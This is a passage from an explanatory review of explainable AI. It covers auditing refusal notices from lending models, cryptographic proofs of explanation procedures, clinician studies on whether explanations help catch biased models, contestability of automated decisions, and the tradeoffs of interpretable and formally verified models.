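Here ε is the error she will tolerate in her estimate, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed numbers. When ε is small, this limit is almost proportional to 1/λ. The paper also describes a method that works with a sample of roughly 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²), ignoring some smaller factors. So when regions are small, halving their size roughly doubles the sample she needs.

The region an explanation covers can become tiny when a model has many features. In one example, the population lies on three nested spheres, and the model approves people on the inner and outer spheres but refuses those on the middle one. Any linear explanation for someone on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, as in the German loan data, that is less than one person in a billion,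 so a sample as large as the world's population would contain at most about seven people in the region.

This is a worst case, and a real lender's explanations may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some methods, particularly Anchors, which is designed to make each region as large as possible, produce checkable explanations when a model has only a few features. Their proof covers yes-or-no decisions and assumes that the regions are small compared with the precision the auditor wants and that the data include continuous features.

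The proof does not cover Shapley values, which come with no region or rule, but that hardly makes them easier to audit. When a SHAP explanation implies nothing about other applicants, as Günther and colleagues found for complex decision trees, no number of decisions about those applicants can contradict it.

The auditor can avoid this problem if she can choose her own cases. She can then run as many cases from one region through the model as she likes, provided they are realistic enough not to trigger a detector like the one Slack and colleagues built. She can also check some claims without examining a whole region. For example, she can test a notice's claim that lower credit use would have led to approval by rerunning that one application with lower credit use.

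### What 300 checks can establish

When the auditor can check each explanation by itself, ordinary sampling works well. Suppose she picks 300 refusal notices at random, each stating that correcting the listed problems would have led to approval. She makes the corrections and runs the applications again, and the model approves all 300. If 1% of the lender's notices were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the notices are false.

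To rule out a failure rate of p with this confidence, the auditor needs about 3/p notices with no failures, or about 3,000 notices for a rate of 0.1%. This number does not depend on how many features the model has or, for a large lender, on how many people it refuses. The result about auditing from the outside still holds, because an auditor without access to the model could also pick 300 explanations at random but would have to find enough people in each of 300 regions.

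The calculation depends on three conditions, and a hostile firm could undermine each. The first is that the check is valid. If it catches only half of all false notices, 300 passes show that the failure rate is below about 2%, and no more than that. If the auditor scored the bank's notices by the same measure that the bank's software had used to choose them, no notice could fail, and the check would provide no evidence.

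The auditor also has to test the same model that made the decisions. A firm could connect her to a cleaner version, or replace the model after she leaves. An honest firm might cause the same problem with a routine update.

Finally, the auditor must draw her cases at random from all the refusals, so that they reflect real use. If the firm picks them, it can leave out the awkward ones. Even a random sample supports a claim only about the average failure rate across all refusals. If one refused applicant in ten is self-employed, her sample will include about 30 of them, and even if all 30 explanations pass, the failure rate in that group could be almost 10%.

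The result may also be less reassuring than it sounds. A lender that refuses 100,000 people a year could have a failure rate just under 1% and still send false reasons to almost 1,000 of them.

### Giving the auditor more access

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a third-party auditor with more access to the model as the only way forward. An auditor who can query the model can run the 300 checks and test for discrimination. If she can also see the code and training data, she can look for a hidden detector and confirm that the firm ran its explanation method properly. Firms will resist, since their models are valuable trade secrets. Under the CJEU's arrangement, disputed material goes to an authority or court instead of the applicant. This could accommodate both sides, but the authority would need someone with the skill and time to run the tests.

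Firms could also provide explanations that are easier to audit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes one kind, which relies on a verifier, a program that tries to prove facts about a model. The verifier sorts the features into those that provably make no difference to the output within a stated range, those for which it has found a change that alters the output, and those it cannot settle. Reporting the unsettled features is an advantage, because most explanation methods give every feature a number whether or not they have established anything about it. But the explanation will not be much use if the verifier cannot settle most of the features of a large model.

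### Proving that the firm followed the procedure

Cryptography can let outsiders check a secret model without seeing it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a bank that explains its decisions with LIME. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model without revealing it. It then sends each applicant a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant confirm that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but reveals nothing else about the model.

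Because LIME uses random variations, the bank could have rerun it until it liked the answer. Yadav and colleagues prevented this by having the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, which together determine the variations. The bank can also commit to LIME's settings, so it cannot adjust them for individual applicants.

Each proof took up to about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. A bank that refused 100,000 people a year would need roughly 100 days of computing on one server like the researchers', which it could easily afford. However, the models were very small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees. Proofs for larger models would take more computing.

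The system would stop a bank from making up explanations or using one model for decisions and another for explanations, but it would not make LIME faithful. The bank could still send our applicant the false prediction that LIME makes about her credit use under very wide weighting, along with a valid proof that the bank had followed the procedure.

The proof would not expose a dishonest model either. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions and give innocent-looking explanations, then commit to that model. They suggest that the bank should also have to prove how it trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method of building models from many decision trees. The proof shows that the committed model came from running the stated training procedure on a committed dataset. This would make it harder to secretly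 add a detector, but the bank could still choose misleading data.

Other researchers are applying similar ideas to the influence of training data on a model. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves that someone correctly calculated a Shapley-style value for each piece of data. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) try to verify how good someone else's estimates of the data's influence are. Their checker tests the estimates by retraining the model a limited number of times. That number depends on the accuracy the checker wants, but not on the size of the dataset.

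For a refusal notice, the bank could commit to its model and directly prove that the model would have approved this applicant with lower credit use, without using an explanation method. That requires proofs for one or two runs of the model, whereas Yadav and colleagues' version of LIME needed 300. It would also establish a fact about the model rather than about the explanation procedure. The bank would still decide which true claims to prove, so the applicant might never learn about the one that would have helped her most.

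## Do explanations help people notice and challenge wrong decisions?

Explanations do little to help professionals catch an AI system's mistakes. On average, people who see a prediction with an explanation perform only slightly better than people who see the prediction alone. People challenging a decision made about them have a harder task, because they have to persuade someone else that it was wrong. An explanation can suggest where to look for a mistake, but it rarely proves there was one.

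### Trust, accuracy and reliance

Researchers can ask people whether they trust a system and like its explanations, or count how many decisions people get right. They can also measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice.

High ratings are a poor substitute for the other measures, because a doctor who trusts a system more may follow its mistakes as well as its good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of AI systems in general, found that 28 of 57 studies reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, but only 11 documented a desirable change in clinicians' behaviour. Even 11 may be too high, because the review counted fewer overrides as desirable, although clinicians should override wrong advice.

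Another 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time by themselves and 87.7% of the time with an AI prediction. Adding a saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5%, but the gain over the prediction alone was small enough to be due to chance. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies, of which only two showed explanations to clinical users. None of the 20 tested whether explanations influenced clinicians' decisions.

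### When the model is biased

The most informative medical experiment deliberately gave clinicians bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

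The clinicians first assessed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see image explanations as well.

| What clinicians saw | Approximate accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
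|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | 76% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | 77% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | 62% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | 64% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not (confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. That is slightly too strong, since the interval runs from a small increase in the harm to a reduction of more than half. But even at the top of the interval, clinicians would do about 4 points worse than with no AI.

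The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations of the AI's predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had expected clinicians to notice the problem and disregard the predictions. Instead, the clinicians became worse, mainly at ruling out conditions that patients did not have.

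Clinicians with real patients might take more care than the participants in this online survey, but they might also have less time. The participants were younger than average, and specialists might have understood the images better. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that doctors can be relied on to spot a faulty model by looking at its explanation.

### Do explanations help on average?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people chose between options. People who received predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of that benefit came from the predictions. Compared with predictions alone, explanations added 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If participants' accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points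 around the average, explanations would add less than one point.

The gain was even smaller in better-conducted experiments. Haag estimates it at 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at 0.28 in experiments with a high risk. The gain did not differ significantly between people who saw feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples of similar cases.

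Results in medicine are also mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, includes 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

One of the more encouraging results comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), in which 76 dermatologists tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The AI system explained its predictions by pointing out visual characteristics that dermatologists already use and marking where they appeared. Accuracy rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

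Each dermatologist assessed only 16 images, so the average gain was less than half an image. All of them also saw the images first with predictions alone and later with explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same images twice. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely because doctors tend not to remember medical images well. That is reasonable, but showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have been a better safeguard.

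### Agreeing more is not the same as judging better

An explanation can improve people's accuracy just by making them agree with a system that is usually right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so anything that persuaded participants to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

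Including some wrong advice does not entirely solve the problem. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people follow 85% of its correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. They respond appropriately in 78 cases, 68 by following good advice and 10 by rejecting bad advice. If explanations make them 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, they respond appropriately in 81 cases. Appropriate reliance has improved, even though they now accept 11 of the system's mistakes instead of 10.

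*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in plain language increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on people's willingness to follow advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It also did not find that people rejected wrong advice measurably less often, so its participants may have fared better than those in the invented example.

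Other researchers have found signs that explanations can lead people to rely too much on automated advice. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an income-prediction experiment by Chen and colleagues in which feature-based explanations tended to make people follow wrong advice more often. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

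### When explanations are more likely to help

An explanation should be most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the problem from scratch. A doctor can quickly compare a patient's details with a published guideline, as in the FDA's kidney-failure example. A patch of colour on an X-ray marks the area that influenced the model's output, but she has to read the X-ray herself to find out whether that area shows pneumonia.

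This may be why the dermatologists benefited, since they could look at the marked area and decide whether the named characteristic was there. But Chanda and colleagues did not vary how easy the explanations were to check, so their experiment cannot confirm this. Easy checking also has limits, because a patient might match the criteria for a treatment and still need a different one for some other reason.

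Explanations can also prompt people to reconsider. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a 2025 study of radiology reports, describes cases in which the reader and the AI were both wrong at first, and readers moved towards the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong one. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which explanations of an AI's general logic helped experts judge their own ability and so decide better when to delegate a task to the AI. That could help a hospital divide up its work, but it is different from noticing that the AI has misdiagnosed a particular patient.

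### Why user studies cannot establish faithfulness

Suppose two hospitals use different models that make the same predictions for the same patients, and doctors at both see identical heatmaps highlighting the lungs. The first model does rely on the lungs, but the second relies on a label that the X-ray machine prints in the corner. Since the doctors see the same things, there is no reason for their trust, accuracy or reliance to differ, so measuring these would not reveal which hospital has the false heatmaps.

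Asking doctors which explanation they prefer could be misleading, because a heatmap that highlights the lungs looks much more sensible than one that highlights a label. Doctors' ratings were also misleading in the medical hint tests described earlier.

Researchers could get some evidence of faithfulness by asking people to predict what the model will do in new cases and comparing those predictions with its behaviour. But doctors might predict correctly from medical knowledge alone, so the test would need controls like those Mayne and colleagues used with language models.

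Conversely, an explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the person who reads it. The images in the pneumonia experiment seem to have correctly shown that the biased models relied on irrelevant features. Some clinicians may not have known how to read the images, some may have assumed that the model had found something too subtle for them to see, and some may have accepted the prediction before they looked. Training might help clinicians who couldn't read the images, but it would probably do less for those who had already accepted the prediction. A hospital therefore has to test whether explanations match the model and, separately, whether they help its own doctors catch more mistakes.

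### Changing the next decision or reversing the last one

A doctor who distrusts a model can ignore it, but a refused loan applicant has to convince the lender. Suppose the lender tells her that she would have got the loan if she had owed £2,000 less. If the debt is real, she can pay it off and apply again. This is recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a better decision later. If the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, she needs contestability, the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed.

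Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that seeking recourse and challenging a decision often require different information. If a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he were three years younger, he can't use this for recourse, but it might be an excellent basis for a complaint. A firm also has less reason to help with a complaint than with recourse, since it could lose money or trust by admitting a mistake.

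The GDPR gives some people a right to contest automated decisions but does not specify what evidence should be enough to win. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to answer that question by defining what makes a decision correct. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose chance of repayment is above a threshold τ. There are three decisions to compare:

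- Actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ
- Epistemically correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ
- Normatively correct decision: approve if y = 1

Here x̃ is the information the lender has recorded about the applicant, and x is the true information. The model's estimate of her chance of repayment is p̂, and p is the real chance for people with her characteristics. The outcome y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not.

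A lender might require a 90% chance of repayment. If its model estimates an applicant's chance at 87% when people like her have a 94% chance, refusing her is epistemically incorrect. Refusing another applicant whose real chance is 85% is epistemically correct. If he would have repaid, the refusal is still normatively incorrect, though nobody could have known that for certain at the time.

These definitions measure the lender against its own policy. They do not cover whether 90% is a reasonable threshold or whether the lender should use a particular characteristic. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, which affects how far their argument applies.

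### An error somewhere nearby

People often judge an explanation by comparing it with a rule of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such comparisons. A counterfactual can conflict with the rule that very similar people should get the same decision. A LIME explanation can conflict with the rule that a change in one direction, such as a rise in income, should never count against an applicant. An explanation from Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision, can conflict with a belief that certain facts are enough for approval.

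In their example, a model trained on German credit data refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances. If such a small difference should not matter, the model must be wrong about one of the two requests. But the counterfactual does not show that the refusal was the mistake, because perhaps the model should have refused both.

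Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a conflict with a counterfactual or an anchor shows that some decision near the applicant's case is wrong. A conflict with LIME shows only that some probability near her case is wrong. For example, suppose a model lowers her estimated chance of repayment from 40% to 38% when her income rises. That may be absurd, but if the threshold is 50% and her real chance is also below 50%, refusing her is correct at either income. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a conflict with LIME is a weak reason to overturn a refusal because most models make errors somewhere.

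The argument depends on the applicant establishing a further fact that the explanation does not supply. If the lender insists that approving 1,382 would have been right, and agrees that a difference of 38 doesn't matter, it must admit that refusing 1,344 was wrong. If she meets a condition that really is sufficient for approval, the refusal must also be wrong, whatever the anchor shows.

The German example also comes from an unusually bad model. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right for 70% of the people in the data. The example illustrates the logic well, but it doesn't show how often a competent lender's explanations would expose something so absurd.

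### Three stronger kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. These correspond roughly to the ways a decision can go wrong: the model may estimate badly, the data may be false, or the data may leave out something important.

The first is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers with which they start training, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse an applicant while 40 approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. More generally, if the bank picks one model at random and its data are correct:

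chance that the model is wrong about her ≥ min(share approving her, share refusing her)

This is a good reason to look at her case again, but the formula doesn't show which decision most of the models would make. It gives 1% if 99 models would approve her and the bank happened to use the one that refused, which would give her a strong complaint. It also gives 1% if 99 would refuse her and one would approve, although her complaint would then be weak. A bank that followed this proposal should therefore tell her what share of the models would have approved her. Even a large share would not prove that she deserved the loan, since models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

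The second kind of evidence is incorrect data. Suppose the bank has attached another person's court judgment to her file. She proves that it is not hers, the bank reruns the application without it, and the model approves her. The bank could then defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is unreliable, which makes incorrect data the most convincing of the three kinds of evidence in practice. To help people find such errors, Freiesleben and colleagues want to let them see the data used about them and run a limited number of alternative inputs through the model.

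The third is a relevant fact that the model did not consider. For example, an applicant's income might have fallen last year because she was on parental leave, and she might have a letter confirming that she has returned to her old salary. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all available evidence. They prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average with additional information than without it.

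A real bank has no ideal model for interpreting letters from employers, so a person has to judge how much a letter matters. Applicants will also volunteer only the facts that favour them, so a sensible loan officer would ask about the rest of their circumstances, which takes time. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals could be expensive and could reveal commercial secrets, but reply that if a firm can't afford to let people challenge its decisions properly, perhaps it should not automate them.

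### Can an explanation still help someone challenge a decision?

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and count information as useful for contesting a decision if it meets the second, lower standard. The German applicant's counterfactual might well meet it, because a bank that would lend her more money but not less should at least have someone look at her file.

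Discrimination is a stronger counterexample. If a rejected candidate learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white, with everything else the same, he has strong grounds for a challenge. The counterfactual concerns his own case, and it is troubling even if the model predicted his job performance correctly. This limits the claim in the title of Freiesleben and colleagues' paper, though it doesn't refute their argument, which sets such objections aside. Explanations can be enough to challenge a decision when the objection is to the model's reason rather than its accuracy.

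The candidate still has to receive the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote note that changing only his race or only his sex might not alter the outcome, even when changing both would. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 combinations, and an employer with something to hide can disclose a harmless one.

Explanations can also fail to reveal errors in data. One reply to Freiesleben and colleagues is that an explanation need not prove anything if it tells someone which record to check, but a true explanation may not do that. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debts as too high a share of her income. If the bank tells her the share below which it would have approved her, she can see that her actual share is already lower and that something has gone wrong. But the bank might instead tell her that a larger deposit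 would have been enough, which could also be true and would hide the error. Huang and Grote therefore think it is better to show her the data directly.

The loan applicant with four problems is a good test of this reply. If the bank has recorded her credit use incorrectly, her notice will lead her to check the wrong records, because it lists only missed payments and recent inquiries. She would be much more likely to find the mistake if she could see all her data.

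However, a file with several hundred entries would be tedious to check, and she might not recognise many of them. The bank could help by marking every entry that would have changed the decision if it alone had been different. In her case, it would mark high credit use and short history but not missed payments or inquiries. This would miss errors that affected the decision only in combination, so she would still need the whole file.

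An explanation can also help someone work out which overlooked fact to mention. In a hypothetical case from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is likely to suffer from chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have predicted otherwise if he ate meat. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. If he knows enough medicine to make the connection, he can see from the counterfactual that his blood disorder is relevant, though this doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

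Many people would not know enough to notice or challenge a wrong decision on their own, so Huang and Grote suggest letting them ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who understands the system and has seen earlier complaints. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who could ask thousands might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Neither Huang and Grote nor Freiesleben and colleagues tested their proposals on real applicants, so it is unclear how many wrong decisions people would find this way or how much helping them would cost.

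## What other evidence can support a decision system when its explanations are uncertain?

A lender that cannot be sure of its explanations can use a model that people can read, prove narrower statements about its existing model, or test whether its decisions turn out well. It can also write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it and states the remaining doubts. These approaches support different claims, so a lender will usually need more than one.

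| Approach | What it can establish | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable model | How the model calculated a score | Skilled work, sometimes accuracy | Images, free text, very long models |
| Formal explanation | That certain features guarantee an output | Heavy computing | Large models, inputs outside the permitted range |
| Testing decisions and outcomes | How often decisions turn out right | Time, and some loans that go bad | Individual reasons, rare cases, refused applicants |
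| Assurance case | Whether all the evidence supports a stated claim | Paperwork and independent review | Weak evidence, one-sided argument |

### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched everything a model computes would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person who receives it cannot know whether it is wrong about her. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a stand-in model is superfluous if it matches the original perfectly, and otherwise needs a further model to explain the difference, and so on without end.

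This is a good argument against explanations that try to imitate a whole model, but a statement about part of a model's behaviour can be exact without reproducing the rest. For example, it is exactly true that the applicant with four problems would have scored 5.5 and got her loan if she had corrected her credit use, although nobody could rebuild the model from that fact.

Rudin gives a similar example in an appendix. A bank refuses anyone who meets at least one of three conditions: a short credit history and a bad past trade, at least four bad past trades, or a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. Even if the bank had hundreds of such conditions, showing a client the one she meets would fully justify the refusal under its rules.

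This reply doesn't answer all of Rudin's case. Someone has to find a true statement, and a lender can pick one that suits its own interests. If the model is readable and public, the applicant's adviser can look for other true statements.

### What a readable model costs

Researchers often compare credit models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods in 2015 and found that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05.

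Opaque models have improved since. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets about defaults. New systems such as TabPFN-3 performed best on average. Developers train these systems in advance on vast numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A bank then supplies its past loans and a new application, and gets a prediction without further training. The gains were largest when the bank had few loans or few defaults to learn from. These systems may be unusually hard to explain, since each prediction depends on the bank's past borrowers as well as on the neural network.

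A gain over a traditional scorecard, however, is not necessarily a gain over the best readable model. Rudin objects to comparisons between a decision-tree method from 1984 and a neural network from 2018. One newer alternative, the explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate curve for each feature and can include terms for selected pairs:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + … + f₁₂(income, debt)

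The curves can take almost any shape, and a validator can plot and inspect each one. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests by Dessain and colleagues in which this method performed about as well as XGBoost, a popular black box. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be readable, matched XGBoost on two datasets and performed slightly worse on another.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and that one of them won a prize. She helped build that model, so she is not a neutral source, but the organisers had not expected anyone to build a readable model that did as well.

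Rudin's explanation is that a limited amount of data usually fits many models almost equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. This is plausible, but the lender still has to find that simple model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will default, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of the data did not help predict which would perform best. Methods that search for the shortest possible model also took significantly longer to train.

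A lender can constrain part of a complex model's behaviour, for example by requiring that higher debt never lowers someone's estimated risk. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how such constraints affected predictive performance on five public datasets. AUC fell by up to 2.9%, but usually by less than 0.2% on the large datasets. If AUC started at 0.75, a 0.2% loss would mean ranking about 15 more pairs of borrowers wrongly in every 10,000. The lender could then rule out absurd results like the German model's refusal of one loan when it would have approved a slightly larger one. The constrained model may still contain hundreds of trees, so nobody could follow its whole calculation.

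Hybrid models are another compromise. The lender keeps a readable scorecard and adds a separate correction from a more complex model, so anyone can see how much the correction contributed. This works well for applicants whose result depends on the scorecard. But if the pass mark is 6 and the correction raises an applicant's score from 5.8 to 6.2, she passes only because of the correction, which is the part that can't be read.

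The evidence shows that a lender should not assume readable models are less accurate than black boxes, though it does not show that they always match them. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Making this comparison would let a lender find out, with fairly little effort, whether a readable model is as accurate for its own customers.

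### When readable models are still hard to use

Simpler models also reduce data-entry errors. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks got 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, about 73% of defendants would have an error in their file. Rudin describes a readable model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. With three entries, only about 3% of files would contain an error, and defendants could easily check their own.

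Longer models lose much of this advantage. Biecek and Samek (2024) think in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* that as few as ten parameters can make a model difficult to analyse, and real applications often have hundreds. They also worry that people will assume a "transparent" model is correct and unbiased. Afroogh and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which even trained professionals misread or over-trusted tools for understanding models, including a tool for readable models.

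Sometimes people read a shortened version of a model while the full version makes the decisions. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes this problem with an earlier approach, which shows readers a shortened equation but reports results from the full one. A lender that did this would have to test whether the shortened equation was faithful to the full one, as it would with any post-hoc explanation.

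The hypothetical lender's model is already readable. It gives 3 points for missed payments, 2.5 for inquiries and 4 for a short history combined with high credit use. An explainable boosting machine with one pair of features has the same form. The lender still needs a rule for choosing the two principal reasons.

Images and free text are harder because their basic units, such as pixels, mean little by themselves. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts of each species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. These were about as accurate as the networks researchers built them from. The comparisons determine the answer, but the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a viewer may not know why two heads count as similar.

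In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) objects that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He proposes having the language model read a benefits application and extract facts such as employment status, income and residency. A Bayesian network, an explicit map of how these facts affect one another's probabilities, would then do the reasoning. If the facts conflicted, the network would send a question back to the language model. An applicant could challenge a particular link in the network instead of a post-hoc account of the reasoning.

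This would mostly move the problem to the language model rather than solve it. If the model misread a letter and recorded an employee as self-employed, the network could make valid inferences from a false fact. Leonelli has not built the system and acknowledges that translating between language and probabilities is an unsolved problem.

### Proving that certain features guarantee the decision

A formal explanation is a set of features that provably guarantees a model's output. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give a general definition. If x is the case being explained, Ω the set of permitted inputs and E the listed features, then:

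for every x′ in Ω, if x′ has the same values as x for all features in E, the output is the same

The explanation is minimal if removing any feature from the list would break the guarantee.

Suppose the permitted inputs are the 16 combinations of the loan applicant's four problems, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. No two of her problems guarantee a refusal. Missed payments, short history and high credit use together guarantee one, because they add up to 7 even if she has no inquiries. Inquiries, short history and high credit use also guarantee one, with a score of 6.5. Each set of three is a correct and minimal explanation, so the lender has to choose between them. Both sets include short history and high credit use, which a notice based on Shapley values leaves out.

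The result depends heavily on the permitted inputs. If short history and high credit use always occur together, the lender might permit only inputs that have both or neither. Missed payments and high credit use are then enough to explain the refusal, because high credit use implies a short history. If applicants can also have a guarantor, which takes 3 off the score, her first explanation must also include that she has no guarantor. If the lender permits only tiny changes, she might be refused under all of them, and the correct minimal explanation would then list nothing. A formal explanation should therefore always specify the permitted inputs.

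Finding one is slow because the software cannot test each feature separately. If either of two debts is enough for a refusal, clearing only one does not change the decision, so software that tested them separately would wrongly discard both. Many methods therefore work through the features in sequence, and each step requires a proof that takes a lot of computation.

Boumazouza and colleagues found a way to discard features in groups and tested it on networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. Including a final step to make the explanations minimal, the method took an average of 9 to 138 seconds per image, depending on the network. The explanations listed between about 110 and 330 features, and the guarantees covered only slight changes to the images. Even if computed quickly, explanations this long would be useful to engineers but too hard for customers to read.

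Credit models usually have fewer features than image models, so their explanations could be shorter. Calculating these explanations is manageable for some simple models, such as certain kinds of tree, but Boumazouza and colleagues note that it becomes computationally hard for random forests and neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also acknowledges that the proof tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models, although they are improving rapidly.

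Even a perfect proof covers only the model, not the accuracy of the data it receives. If a credit bureau had confused an applicant with someone else, the lender could still prove that the features in her file guaranteed a refusal.

### Testing decisions instead of explaining them

Afroogh and colleagues would rather verify a system's outputs than explain how it produces them. They model this approach on medicine, where doctors have prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical tests showed that it is effective. Under their proposal, experts in each field would agree on tests, certify systems, keep audit trails and let other qualified people challenge the results. Customers would rely on those experts as patients rely on a pharmacist.

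Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, had made a related argument with two colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They wrote that validating medical models thoroughly, both where developers built them and elsewhere, would more directly achieve what people wanted from explanations.

A lender could follow this advice by randomly assigning applications to its old and new models and comparing how many of the resulting loans go unpaid. It could also calculate error rates for each group of borrowers and track how many appeals succeed. In its guidance on models, the Federal Reserve recommends comparing outputs with real outcomes and watching for changes in products, clients and markets that could make a model less reliable. These tests have the advantage that nobody has to define faithfulness first, because they rely on observable facts such as whether a borrower repaid.

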